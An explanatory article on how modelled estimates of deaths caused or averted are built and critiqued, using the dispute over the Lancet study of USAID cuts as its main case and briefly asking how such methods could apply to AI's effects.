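# Modelled Estimates of Lives Lost or Saved, and Whether They Can Measure the Effects of AI

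## What an estimate of deaths caused or prevented compares

A modelled death estimate is a number of deaths, caused or prevented, calculated from a model rather than counted case by case. Health researchers produce these estimates to judge a policy after the fact or to warn about one in advance, and politicians quote them. In June 2026, one such estimate led to a public quarrel in the United States. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said on a podcast that Elon Musk, who had led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, had "possibly sentenced to death" some 4.5 million children by taking apart the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Khanna wanted Congress to subpoena Musk. Musk called Khanna an "evil liar", threatened to sue and told his followers that Khanna should be in prison, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk Threatens To Sue Rep. Khanna For… Citing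 The Lancet* (2026).

Khanna's figure came from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The paper projected that the cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five.

USAID, founded in 1961, was the US government's main foreign aid agency. By 2024 it managed more than $35 billion a year. Its two largest areas of work were humanitarian relief and health, and sub-Saharan Africa received more of its aid than any other region. It paid for HIV drugs, malaria control, food aid and vaccines, and also for schools, farming, sanitation and election monitoring.

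President Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025, and eight days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio exempted life-saving medicine, food and shelter, according to *Yes, Elon Musk is responsible for the deaths of millions* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). On 3 February Musk, whose team was called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote that he had "spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper". On 10 March Rubio announced the end of the review of USAID's programmes. ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete* reported that about 5,200 of the 6,200 programmes had been cancelled and that the State Department would run the rest. USAID stopped delivering aid on 1 July 2025, the Kyiv Independent reported.

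Musk disputes most of what Khanna's remark implies. He says DOGE stopped no validated medical funding, and he and Rubio have both said that nobody has linked any death to the cuts. Khanna's figure of 4.5 million deaths and Musk's denial mostly concern different kinds of death.

### Counted deaths and statistical deaths

A counted death is that of an identifiable person in a known place. To test the official denial, NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children: Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old in Nigeria who had a fatal asthma attack; Purity Wamboi, a sixteen-year-old in Kenya who contracted tuberculosis; and Ibrahim Garba, an eight-year-old in Nigeria who died of typhoid. Their parents believe that losing medical services supported by USAID played a part. ABC News' *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts*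 (2026) summarises more cases that Associated Press reporters found: children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia who died after cuts to rations and nutrition programmes, and women and babies in Nepal who died after prenatal care ended.

If even one of these cases is correct, the claim that nobody died is false. But the list gives only a minimum, since it includes only the deaths that a reporter managed to find. It also relies on an unstated comparison. Blaming the cuts for a child's death implies that the child would have lived had the funding continued, and children in Nigeria died of asthma before 2025 too. Sometimes the implication is easy to believe. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* argues for it in cases where somebody abruptly withdraws medicine or food that a child needs to stay alive and can't get any other way. It is harder to establish when the patient lost access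 to a clinic that might not have treated them in time.

Statistical deaths are the difference between two totals. If 100,000 people would have died in a country in some year, and 117,647 did, then 17,647 extra people died. Those deaths are real, but nobody can say which of the 117,647 they were. Khanna's 4.5 million are statistical deaths. Having three named children, or a shortage of named children, is very little evidence either way about a figure that large. Whether to believe it depends on the two totals and where they came from.

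### A worked example

In an imaginary country of 10 million people, a foreign donor pays for clinics, drugs and bed nets, and 100,000 people die each year. That is ten deaths per thousand people, close to the average in the countries that Cavalcanti and colleagues studied.

The *exposure* is how much of the policy, money or technology a person or country received; here, everyone lives under the donor's programme. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without it: the same country in the same year, with no programme. Nobody ever observes that country, so its deaths have to come from somewhere else, usually from a *rate ratio* (RR), which is the death rate with the exposure divided by the death rate without it. Suppose that research on similar countries gives an RR of 0.85, meaning that the programme lowers the death rate by 15%. Then:

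- deaths in the counterfactual = 100,000 ÷ 0.85 = 117,647
- deaths averted = 117,647 − 100,000 = 17,647

*Deaths averted* are the deaths in the counterfactual minus the deaths that occurred. For any number of recorded deaths D, the formula is D × (1/RR − 1). A common slip is to take 15% of the recorded 100,000 and report 15,000. The 15% is a share of the deaths that would have happened without the programme, and 15% of 117,647 is 17,647. (To avert a death here is also only to postpone it. The sum gives the same weight to a baby who goes on to live for seventy years and to an old man who lives for one more.)

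The RR of 0.85 is a real one. Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated it for the countries that received the most USAID money per person, compared with those that received little or none, and they put a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.93 around it. Both ends of that interval sound like modest adjustments to 0.85. In the imaginary country they do this:

| Rate ratio | Deaths without the programme | Deaths averted |
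|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 128,205 | 28,205 |
| 0.85 | 117,647 | 17,647 |
| 0.93 | 107,527 | 7,527 |

The largest answer is nearly four times the smallest, with the same country and the same 100,000 recorded deaths in every row.

An *uncertainty interval* like this one covers only the sources of error that the model includes. It does not account for a *confounder* that the model leaves out, meaning something that influences both the exposure and deaths and so can create a false link between them. Suppose that donors prefer to work in countries with competent governments, and that these governments also run better hospitals. Aid would then be associated with low death rates even if it did nothing, and the whole interval for its benefit would be too high. Bias can also make aid look worse than it is, because donors send money to countries in the middle of epidemics and famines.

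Most of the criticism of the *Lancet* study concerns confounding. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) contends that USAID's budget rose between 2001 and 2021 while mortality fell, and that the same method would have attributed the fall to anything else that rose in those years, including the S&P 500. Cavalcanti and colleagues adjusted for national income, sanitation, health spending and other differences, and ran further checks. They acknowledge that their design cannot rule out confounding by factors they left out.

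### Looking back and looking forward

Now suppose that the donor leaves and 117,647 people die in the following year. The recorded deaths now come from the country without the programme, and the counterfactual is the country in which the programme continued, with 100,000 deaths. The difference is still 17,647, but it is now called *excess deaths*, meaning the deaths that occurred minus those expected in the counterfactual.

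In both of these cases, somebody has recorded one of the two totals. The same is true of a backward-looking evaluation, such as the *Lancet* study's estimate that USAID prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. In a forecast, both totals are modelled. For the years up to 2030, Cavalcanti and colleagues modelled deaths if US aid stayed at its 2023 level and deaths if it collapsed, then subtracted one total from the other.

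A forecast made this way also assumes, as the evaluation did not have to, that removing aid undoes what providing it achieved. In the imaginary country, nurses trained by the donor might keep working and wells might keep providing clean water, so that deaths rise slowly and never reach 117,647. Or the sudden halt might cause more deaths than the programme had prevented, because patients stop their treatment halfway and the government has had no time to step in. An RR of 0.85 estimated from years of steady funding does not show which of these will happen.

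Khanna's figure of 4.5 million child deaths comes from the study's forecast. By the study's yearly figures, only about a quarter of those children would have died by the time he spoke, and the rest would die later if the cuts lasted. His phrase "possibly sentenced to death" describes that fairly. The headline of Yank-Jacobs's article, which holds Musk responsible for "the deaths of millions", presents the projected deaths as if they had already happened.

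### Four inputs

Every estimate of this kind needs a measure of exposure, an effect size (usually a relative risk), a counterfactual, and data on deaths. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

The exposure in the example covered the whole country. If the programme reached only the half of the country where half of the deaths occurred, it averted 8,824 deaths rather than 17,647. For USAID, the exposure is hard to determine. Rubio's 83% is a share of programmes, which is a poor guide to the share of money or patients, and Asterisk's *Forecast Series* notes that the government reinstated some funding after an outcry. Even with good accounts, researchers must choose which measure of spending to use. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank that multiplies lost dollars by lives saved per dollar, estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives lost from the fall in current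 spending. For the fall in commitments to future spending, it estimated 670,000 to 1,600,000, according to a CNN report that the local broadcaster KION carried.

The table above shows how much the estimate depends on the effect size. It also depends on the counterfactual, because an RR compares the programme with its absence and does not account for what would have replaced it. The imaginary government might have bought some of the drugs itself, so that deaths would have reached only 110,000. The programme would then have averted 10,000 deaths, even though its clinics, patients and medicines were the same. Cavalcanti and colleagues set USAID funding to zero for their backward-looking figure and held everything else constant.

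The count of deaths can also be wrong. If registrars in the imaginary country miss one death in ten, the true total is 111,111 and the programme averted 19,608. This error is small compared with the others as long as the registrars miss the same share every year, but they may miss a larger share after an aid cut. The Associated Press reported that many of the front-line workers who collected mortality data lost their jobs because of aid cuts, so recorded deaths could hold steady or even fall in a place where more people are dying.

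Each input can be wrong independently of the others, so refuting one rarely settles how many deaths were caused or prevented. If the *Lancet* study's RR is too strong, its totals are too high, but how many people the cuts have killed remains open, and estimates that don't use that RR still run to hundreds of thousands a year. The critic in Reason accepts this, calling the lower estimates "serious attempts to get at the truth" while faulting their data and methods too. Lee Crawfurd, a researcher at the Center for Global Development who was not involved in the *Lancet* study, told CNN that "we should take the precise numbers with caution" but that the study's overall conclusion was probably correct and people would die in large numbers.

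The same test applies to claims from the other side. Musk wrote in June that "USAID money killed millions", and in late November that the agency had "caused a lot of death". *Musk's lies can't erase DOGE's deadly legacy* (Legum, 2026) traced the November claim to a post about $817 million of spending on foreign elections, including election observers and civic education. At best, that figure measures exposure. Musk cited no deaths and gave no effect size or account of what would have happened without the spending. Khanna's number may well be too high, but a reader can check each part of the estimate to find the weak one, which isn't possible with Musk's claims.

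Raw Story's *Musk doubles down on USAID meltdown* (2026), citing the magazine *Mother Jones*, reports that Musk can expect a congressional investigation under the new Democratic majority. It also repeats an estimate of more than 780,000 deaths in the year after January 2025 from Impact Counter, a project that models how policies affect health.

### Why the question arises for AI

More than a billion people now use AI, and people have begun to argue about how many deaths it causes or prevents. Critics attribute suicides to conversations with chatbots and early deaths to air pollution from data centres. Promoters point to the crashes that driverless cars avoid and the patients hospital software might save, and some also blame laws that slow AI down for the deaths a faster rollout would have prevented.

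All of these are comparisons with a world that nobody observed, and they need the same four inputs. A few have better data than the foreign aid estimates did. A company that runs driverless cars knows how many miles they have driven, and serious crashes in rich countries leave police records. So many people use chatbots that a suicide by a user may have nothing to do with the chatbot, and it is hard to find a comparison group that differs from users only in not using one. The technology also changes within months. A foreign aid researcher could pool twenty-one years of data by assuming that a dollar of aid had roughly the same effect throughout, but an effect size for a chatbot may describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn.

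## Estimating the effect of aid by comparing countries

The rate ratio of 0.85 in the worked example is a top-down estimate, inferred from statistical patterns across whole countries rather than by following patients or programmes. Cavalcanti and colleagues looked at whether death rates were lower in the places and years where USAID spent more per person, adjusted for some other differences, and attributed the remaining difference to the agency. Most of the dispute over their estimate of 91.8 million averted deaths is about whether those adjustments were good enough, but there are also problems in the arithmetic that followed.

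### The regression

The data cover 133 low- and middle-income countries in every year from 2001 to 2021, or 2,793 country-years. For each country-year, the researchers used the age-standardised death rate, which is the rate the country would have if its population had a fixed, standard mix of ages. Without this adjustment, a country could look unhealthy just because more of its people lived to old age. The rates come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which models them where governments register few deaths.

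The exposure is the amount USAID paid out per person in a country in a year, for all purposes from HIV drugs to schools. The researchers sorted these amounts into four bands, with cut-offs taken from the distribution of spending among low-income countries.

| Band | USAID money per person per year | Average in the band | RR, all ages (95% interval) | RR, under-fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | up to $1.96 | $0.45 | 1 | 1 |
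| Low | $1.97–3.96 | $2.88 | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) | 0.86 |
| Intermediate | $3.97–7.09 | $5.36 | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.80 |
| High | $7.10 or more | $20.45 | 0.85 (0.78–0.93) | 0.68 |

The paper describes the model behind these numbers in words. As an equation it looks like this:

log(mᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁·Lowᵢₜ + β₂·Midᵢₜ + β₃·Highᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + δ·Shockₜ

m is the expected death rate in country i in year t. Low, Mid and High equal 1 if the country was in that band that year and 0 otherwise. X is the set of control variables, Shock marks a few unusual years, and γ and δ are their effects. Because the left side is a logarithm, effects multiply, and the RR for a band is e raised to the power of its β. A β₃ of −0.163 gives the RR of 0.85. The researchers fitted the equation by Poisson regression, a standard method for death counts and rates.

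The term αᵢ is the country's fixed effect. It absorbs whatever stayed the same about a country for 21 years, such as its climate or colonial history, so it does not matter that some countries were always poorer than others. The model in effect compares a country's death rate in its high-aid years with its rate in its low-aid years. Only countries that changed bands therefore provide direct information about aid, while the others only help to estimate the other terms.

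The controls are there for things that did change: national income, public spending on health, education and the military, literacy, inequality, water, sanitation, doctors and hospital beds. The researchers entered each as a yes-or-no variable, above or below its median, to match the banded exposure and to limit the influence of extreme values. That discards a lot. Average income per head in these countries more than doubled over the period, from about $6,000 to $13,400, but a country that climbed from $1,500 to $4,000 probably sat below the median the whole time, and the model would record no change in its income at all. (The published table of coefficients has rows for nine controls. Income per head, which the methods section names, isn't one of them.)

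As a check, the researchers ran the same model on deaths from injuries, such as road crashes and falls. These deaths serve as a negative control because USAID's work should have had little effect on them. The researchers found no significant association, with RRs of 0.99, 1.02 and 1.08 in the three bands (reported in the appendix). This is evidence against some kinds of confounding. If aid had gone to countries whose governments and hospitals were already improving, injury deaths should have fallen too. But the test can't detect a confounder that affects only infectious disease, such as another donor's HIV programme.

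Cavalcanti and colleagues also matched countries that received little aid with similar countries that received more, and compared their progress between 2001 and 2021. They tried other cut-offs and left out China and India. They report that the result held in all these checks, and describe it as "strong support for a causal relationship" but don't call it definitive. They acknowledge that the analysis may omit confounders, that it applies to countries rather than individuals, and that it can't show which of USAID's programmes were responsible for the effect.

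### Years that share a trend

Over the study period, USAID money per person in the average country rose by 97%, from $1.38 to $2.71, while the average age-standardised death rate fell by 13%. Country fixed effects do not separate these two trends. If drugs, incomes and mothers' schooling were improving nearly everywhere, a country that moved into a higher funding band in 2010 would have had a lower death rate afterwards even without the extra money.

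The usual remedy is a second set of fixed effects, one for each year. Each absorbs whatever happened to all countries in that year, so the model attributes lower mortality to aid only if mortality fell faster where aid rose faster. The *Lancet* paper is unclear about whether its model includes them. The discussion refers to "two-way fixed effects (for country and year)", but the methods section describes a weaker control, using dummy (yes-or-no) variables for 2008–09, 2013–14, 2015–16 and 2020–21 to account for global economic and health shocks. A note to the results lists slightly different shock years. The model seems to lack full year effects, since a critic who worked through the appendix to rebuild it reports that the researchers deliberately left them out.

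If so, the main model assumes the same underlying level of mortality in the other thirteen years from 2001 to 2019, after adjusting for the controls. Those controls are the yes-or-no variables that miss most of the growth in income. The coefficients for aid could therefore include some of the worldwide decline in deaths. The researchers did test other sets of time variables and say the findings held.

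Aaron Brown complained in Reason that the method would have credited the S&P 500 with saving lives. He has a point about a model with dummies for eight years out of 21. He would be wrong about a model with full year effects, which would absorb the S&P 500 completely because it has the same value for every country in a given year.

A dummy variable for 2020 lets the death rate shift that year by the same proportion in every country. The year stays in the data, and the model still compares countries that got more aid in 2020 with countries that got less. This weakens Brown's claim in an earlier Reason article, *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* (2025), that the researchers used the dummies to ignore years in which aid went along with higher mortality.

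### A partial replication

Cavalcanti and colleagues used public data but did not publish their merged dataset or code. In July 2025 a sceptical blogger collected what data he could and fitted a much simpler model of deaths from all causes per head of population, using 2,393 country-years from 129 countries. The model included country fixed effects but no controls or year terms.

The blogger first entered spending as a plain dollar amount. The coefficient was −0.00456 (p = 0.027), or about 0.5% fewer deaths for each extra dollar per person. At the high band's average of $20.45, that implies an RR of about 0.91 relative to the baseline. This contradicts Brown, who wrote in Reason that simple regression showed no correlation between USAID spending and falling mortality. The blogger then grouped spending into bands, with the following results. Coefficients are in brackets, and an asterisk marks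 p < 0.05.

| Version | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published RRs, with controls | 0.94* | 0.91* | 0.85* |
| No controls, bands pooled over all years | 0.97 (−0.035) | 0.90 (−0.110)* | 0.86 (−0.145)* |
| No controls, bands redrawn each year | 0.98 (−0.020) | 0.93 (−0.070) | 0.94 (−0.062) |
| No controls, pooled bands, negative binomial | 0.98 (−0.019) | 1.00 (0.005) | 0.95 (−0.054) |

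The pooled version comes very close to the published figures. It uses the same dollar cut-offs every year, so countries moved into higher bands as aid budgets grew, while mortality fell around the world. When the blogger redrew the bands each year, a country could change band only if its aid rose or fell relative to other countries, and the apparent benefit in the top band shrank from 14% to 6%. We would expect this if the pooled bands had picked up the worldwide fall in mortality, but it isn't proof, because the redrawn bands also measure aid badly. A dollar buys about as many bed nets whether or not neighbouring countries also receive one.

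The last row uses negative binomial regression, which allows death counts to vary more widely than Poisson regression does. When fitted to counts, it also gives small countries nearly as much weight as large ones, whereas large countries dominate the Poisson estimate. The weaker result may therefore mean that aid was associated with lower mortality mainly in countries with large populations.

The blogger concluded that the researchers had probably tried different models until one gave an impressive answer. He also thought their results were too tidy, because the benefit rose in order from the low band to the high for all eight causes of death that they linked to aid. He calculated that if each cause had an 80% chance of coming out in order, all eight would do so only 17% of the time. That calculation assumes the eight are independent, but they are not, because they come from the same countries,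 budgets and clinics. He checked the final digits of the published figures for signs of fabrication and found none. He also reran his own dollar-amount analysis a thousand times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the low-income countries, and the result mostly held.

A reader objected that he had removed all fourteen controls, ten ordinary ones and four for time. Controls that predict mortality reduce noise, and without them a true effect can easily lose its statistical significance. Most people, even in poor countries, die of causes such as heart disease and stroke, so a test on deaths from all causes can miss a large drop in deaths from malaria or HIV. The reader also pointed out that the negative binomial model still gives a significant result with the controls included, according to the study's appendix.

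These objections are good reasons not to read the bottom two rows as "no effect". With bands redrawn yearly, the 95% interval for the top band runs from 0.86 to 1.03, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The objections explain less well why the estimate changed so much when only the bands changed, since the pooled version had no controls either. The obvious next test, which the reader suggested, is to run the full model with an effect for every year.

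### Aid that follows need, and controls that follow aid

Donors often send money to places already in crisis, which tends to make aid look worse than it is. *Did Elon Musk Kill Millions?*, a hostile Substack essay, also raises this as a problem for the model. But timing can reverse the bias. Suppose that a famine peaks in one year, aid arrives the next, and a good harvest ends the famine. The country will then be healthier in its high-aid year than in the year before, and the regression will attribute the improvement to the aid. War could have a similar effect if aid workers leave when the fighting starts and return when it ends.

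Other donors are probably a bigger problem. Brown points out in Reason that much of USAID's money went to countries that also received aid from elsewhere, and the study lists no control for other donors. The HIV results suggest that this matters. In the high band, Cavalcanti and colleagues found 65% lower mortality from HIV, and they credit USAID with preventing 25.5 million HIV deaths by 2021. They also cite an official estimate that PEPFAR, the US government's global HIV programme, had saved more than 25 million lives by 2024. USAID handled 60% of PEPFAR's bilateral HIV assistance in 2023. If both figures were right, USAID's part of the programme would have saved about as many people by 2021 as the whole programme had by 2024. More likely, the study's USAID coefficient includes some of the effect of other agencies' work.

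Researchers usually address confounding by adding controls, but some controls bias the estimate. For example, USAID paid for wells and pipes. If piped water saves lives, a model that holds it constant leaves out part of what the aid achieved and underestimates the benefit. Brown objects in Reason that USAID itself could affect every control the researchers tested, 48 by his count. He argues that this can produce illusory benefits, but controlling for piped water more likely makes the estimated benefit too small.

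Controlling for health spending can create a bias in favour of aid. Two countries might have equally high health spending for different reasons, one because USAID built up its health service and the other because its government is responding to an epidemic that is killing people. A model that holds health spending constant will compare the two and find lower mortality in the country that received aid, but the difference is due to the other country's epidemic. Health spending is a *collider* here, which is the statistical term for a variable that both the exposure (aid) and the outcome (mortality) influence.

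It is safer to control for conditions as they were before the programme began. *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact*, by the US health policy research group KFF, does this with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in mortality in recipient countries with the change elsewhere. Its controls include baseline population, baseline income per head and whether a country had received US money for HIV before 2004, none of which PEPFAR could have altered. But baseline controls can't account for anything that happens later, such as a war.

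### From rate ratios to 91.8 million deaths

Cavalcanti and colleagues converted the RRs into deaths by using the model to predict mortality in each country and year with and without USAID funding. The difference was 91,839,663 deaths, including 30.4 million among children under five. They say the total is equivalent to 7.0% of all deaths in the period.

The paper does not set out its calculation, but that percentage makes it possible to check the result. If 91.8 million is 7.0% of deaths, there were about 1.31 billion deaths in the 133 countries. But the United Nations figure for the whole world in 2001, including rich countries, was 52.4 million. Over 21 years that makes 1.1 billion, and later growth in the number of deaths does not close the gap. The likely cause is age standardisation. The countries' average standardised death rate over the period was about 10.5 per thousand, and multiplying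 it by their combined population gives 1.29 billion deaths over the 21 years. Many of these countries have young populations, so their standardised death rates are higher than their actual death rates. If the researchers applied standardised rates to real populations, their total of 91.8 million is too high even if every RR is correct.

The overall 7.0% reduction in deaths is also odd. China and India, with 43% to 46% of the population of the 133 countries, were in the baseline band, where the RR is 1 by definition, so all the averted deaths must have come from the other countries. Aid would have had to cut deaths there by around 12% on average to produce the overall figure, which is more than the effect of the intermediate band. But the average country received $2.71 per person in 2021, which puts it in the low band, and less than that in 2001. If every country except China and India had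 been in the low band for all 21 years, the total deaths averted would have been about 45 million.

The paper's own forecast also suggests a lower figure. It predicts that the complete loss of USAID would cause about 2.45 million deaths a year, whereas 91.8 million lives saved over 21 years is 4.4 million a year. How the researchers ran the simulation may explain this, but the published RRs do not obviously produce 91.8 million and better fit a figure of around half that.

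The uncertainty interval is also oddly narrow. It runs from 85.7 million to 98.3 million, or 7% either side of the estimate, but the RRs behind it are far less certain. In the imaginary country, the largest answer from the high band's interval was nearly four times the smallest, and the low band's interval runs from a 1% to an 11% reduction in deaths. If each of the three bands supplied a third of the averted deaths and the errors in the three RRs were unrelated, the interval for the total would be about 39% either side. In fact the errors are related, because all three RRs use the same baseline, so the interval should be wider still. The forecast relies on the same RRs, and its interval is about 40% either side.

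An interval as narrow as 7% could arise if the simulation drew a separate random error for each country, so that overestimates in some countries cancelled underestimates in others. Errors in an RR don't cancel this way, because if 0.85 is wrong, it is wrong in every country. The researchers write that they ran 100,000 simulations to get a more accurate interval, but extra runs only make the result more stable and can't correct a simulation that treats shared errors as separate.

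In a reply to a reader on the website of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Brown objects that the interval was also calculated as if the choice of controls were certain, although the researchers chose nine of 48 candidates without registering their choice in advance. He adds that eight significant figures "on a counterfactual body count is a bit much".

### Is there a ceiling?

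Brown's best-known argument needs no regression. In 2001, he writes in Reason, 8.4 people died for every thousand alive in the world. Had that rate stayed the same, 370,000 more people would have died in 2002 than did, 750,000 more in 2003, and 79 million more over the whole period. So all the progress in the world, from every cause, saved 79 million lives, and USAID can't have saved 92 million of them. He adds that 47 million of the 79 million were in China, which got very little from USAID, and that average death rates in the least developed countries went up. (That last claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths worldwide, from 10.1 million in 2000 to 4.8 million in 2023.)

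Kobe Yank-Jacobs replied in *The Argument* that the world's population had also aged. An older population has a higher death rate if nothing else changes, so keeping the rate level would have been an achievement. Brown accepts this in *Reason* and calculates that 160 million more people would have died if the death rate at each age had stayed at its 2001 level. This lowers the study's figure from 116% of the world's progress to 58%, which Brown still considers absurd.

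Even after correcting for age, the number of deaths averted can exceed the observed decline in deaths, because it is measured against a world without aid, where mortality might have risen above its 2001 level. Suppose 100,000 people die each year in a country, and an epidemic arrives that would kill another 20,000 a year. If a donor's drugs prevent 15,000 of those deaths, recorded deaths still rise to 105,000 a year, although the donor has averted 15,000. HIV, which accounts for more than a quarter of the study's total, was an epidemic of this kind in much of Africa.

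The 2001 death rate also already reflected the effects of aid. USAID was forty years old by then and was paying for clinics and vaccines. The study's counterfactual removes that money too, so mortality would start above the 2001 level, even before accounting for later progress. Measuring from 2001 counts only changes after that year, so it leaves out deaths that existing programmes went on preventing.

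Brown's comparison still has some value as a test of plausibility. He puts USAID at about a sixth of the world's official aid at its peak, and economic growth, new medicines and governments' own spending also contributed to the decline in mortality. The 160 million also includes progress in China and in rich countries, where USAID did little or nothing, so its share of the decline in the countries it did help would have to be above 58%. A reader could accept that mortality would have risen in some places without aid and still find that share too large for one agency.

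The *Lancet* has since published formal critiques of the study and a reply from its authors. In *Reason*, Brown calls the reply a "non-response". According to the magazine, the journal has not corrected or retracted the study.

### A comparison country made from eight others

There is another way to construct the missing counterfactual, and researchers had used it on USAID before the cuts. Weiss, Piya and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the impact of donor programs on child mortality*, picked eight African countries to which USAID gave a lot of money for child health and malaria every year from 1999 to 2016: Ghana, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique, Senegal, Uganda and Zambia. They averaged these into a single case, weighted by births. (Several members of the team worked for contractors of USAID or the State Department.)

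No single country resembled that average closely enough to serve as a comparison, so they built one. In the *synthetic control* method, a computer searches a pool of countries without the treatment for the weights that best reproduce the treated case in the years before treatment. The weighted average then stands in for the treated case in the years after. If wⱼ is the weight on comparison country j, the estimated effect in year t is:

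effectₜ = (child death rate in the treated case)ₜ − Σ wⱼ·(child death rate in country j)ₜ

The pool had 48 countries, and the weights came from data for 1980 to 1998. Eight countries received some weight: Chad 59%, and Eritrea, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Mongolia, Namibia, Niger and Swaziland (now Eswatini) between 3% and 8% each. The synthetic version matched the treated countries very closely. In 1998, both had 167.31 deaths before the age of five per thousand births. The treated countries then had fewer deaths than the synthetic version, with 2 fewer per thousand births in 1999, 28 fewer in 2005 and 38 fewer by 2016. The average gap was 29.

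Weiss and colleagues tested whether chance could produce such a gap by repeating the exercise for each of the 48 comparison countries, as if it had been the treated one. Hardly any developed as large a gap relative to how closely they had matched their own synthetic versions beforehand. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the treatment had begun in 1991, and no gap appeared in the years that followed.

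The method has a clear advantage over the *Lancet* regression because the comparison countries live through the same years as the treated ones, so a worldwide fall in child deaths affects both groups and drops out of the difference. But even if the two groups match well before 1999, something other than USAID could have set them apart afterwards. Chad makes up more than half of the comparison, and the researchers could not explain why it got so much weight. Without Chad, the average gap falls to 19. When they estimated the effect for each country separately, the average was 16.5. Uganda and Zambia showed very large benefits, many of the others showed small ones, and a few had more child deaths than their synthetic versions.

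The treated countries also started with higher vaccination rates, with 48% of young children receiving the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, compared with 30% in the synthetic version. This may mean that their health services would have improved faster even without the aid. Nearly three-quarters of the final gap had opened by 2005, before malaria funding began to surge in 2006. If the funding caused the gap, we might expect the gap to have widened fastest after the surge began.

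Weiss and colleagues consider 17 to 28 fewer deaths per thousand births a reasonable estimate. That is 10% to 17% of these countries' starting rate, and probably a somewhat larger share of what the rate would otherwise have been later, because child mortality was falling in most places. The *Lancet* study's reductions for under-fives were 14% in the low band, 20% in the intermediate and 32% in the high. The synthetic control estimate is compatible with the first two reductions but gives little support to the third.

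An analysis of the President's Malaria Initiative, a US programme that USAID led, produced a similar estimate. It compared 19 recipient countries in sub-Saharan Africa with 13 others between 1995 and 2014. It included an effect for every year and controls for other large funders, both of which the *Lancet* model appears to lack. The risk of a child dying before the age of five was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 4% to 26%).

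## Building a death toll up from programmes and patients

A bottom-up estimate starts with something aid pays for, such as a year of HIV drugs or a dollar of food relief. Researchers work out how many deaths one unit of it prevents and multiply by the number of units lost. They can often take the effect from studies of patients, so they don't have to separate the effect of aid from everything else that happened in whole countries after 2001. But they need to know how many units people lost, and whether those units would have prevented as many deaths as the average one.

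Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used the simplest formula of this kind:

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

### What it costs to save a life

The lives saved per dollar come from an earlier Center for Global Development calculation. For HIV, it begins with the 20.6 million people whose antiretroviral drugs the US supported. Half of people with untreated HIV die within about 12.5 years, which the researchers converted into a death rate of 8% a year. On that basis, the drugs save 1.65 million lives a year. The US spent $6.4 billion a year on HIV, or $3,883 per life saved.

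The 8% may be too high. If 8% of a group died each year, half would be dead in a little over eight years. A steady death rate that left half the group dead after 12.5 years would be about 5.4% a year, which would lower the estimate of lives saved to 1.1 million. But the risk of death rises the longer a person has had the virus, and many of these patients caught it years ago, so 8% may not be far wrong for them.

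For most kinds of aid, the researchers also made a second estimate by another method.

| Type of aid | Cost per life saved, main method | Cost per life saved, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | $3,883 | $2,188 |
| Tuberculosis | $2,150 | – |
| Malaria | $4,826 | $1,216 |
| Vaccines | $2,059 | $53,409 |
| Humanitarian and food aid | $17,835 | $1,134,455 |

The alternative estimates for HIV, malaria and vaccines are top-down, because they compare death rates in countries or periods with more and less aid. They should account for what other funders would have done without the US, which ought to make aid look less effective, but for HIV and malaria it looks more effective. The HIV alternative estimates that the programme saves 2.9 million lives a year, while even assuming that every patient would otherwise go without drugs gives only 1.65 million. Either the programme does a lot of good beyond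 the drugs, for example by preventing infections at birth, or the cross-country studies overestimate its effect. The researchers mention both possibilities and prefer the lower number.

The method is weakest for humanitarian aid. For their main estimate, the researchers compared death rates in places with more and fewer aid workers during a handful of emergencies, including those in Darfur and north-east Nigeria. They applied the difference to the 128 million people whom the United Nations counted as "reached" by aid in 2023, assuming that being reached amounts to six months of good support. They call that assumption arbitrary, and assuming three months instead would halve the number of lives saved. The alternative estimate uses a trial of food aid in Niger and an estimate of how far improved nutrition lowers child mortality. It puts the number of lives saved by US aid at about 9,000 a year,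 roughly a sixtieth of the main estimate of 549,000. The researchers think 9,000 is much too low, because relief includes more than food and sudden starvation kills more readily than long-term hunger.

### The base year

In December 2025, the Center for Global Development updated the formula's second term, the dollars cut. It used $17,837 per life for humanitarian aid and $3,457 for all health aid, which is the $9.5 billion in the four health rows divided by 2.75 million, the main method's estimate of the lives that money saves. It then compared the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, with each of the two years before.

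| Spending measure and base year | Health cut | Humanitarian cut | Implied deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlays (money paid out), against 2023 | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | 510,000 |
| Outlays, against 2024 | $3.1bn | $1.9bn | 1,008,000 |
| Obligations (money committed), against 2023 | $0.8bn | $8.0bn | 670,000 |
| Obligations, against 2024 | $3.8bn | $8.8bn | 1,598,000 |

Changing the base year from 2023 to 2024 doubles the death toll in the first two rows, even though the total cut is slightly smaller ($5.1 billion rather than $5.4 billion). The toll rises because more of the cut falls on health aid, which at these prices saves about five times as many lives per dollar as humanitarian aid. The US spent unusually heavily on health in 2024, described as "a big year" in a later Center for Global Development analysis.

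Neither year is obviously the right one. The formula also gives an odd result for the period before the cuts. Between 2023 and 2024, health outlays rose by about $2.3 billion and humanitarian outlays fell by about $2.6 billion. If the prices are right, that shift saved half a million extra lives in 2024. More likely, much of the shift reflects when the government paid its bills, and outlays are an imprecise measure of how many patients were treated.

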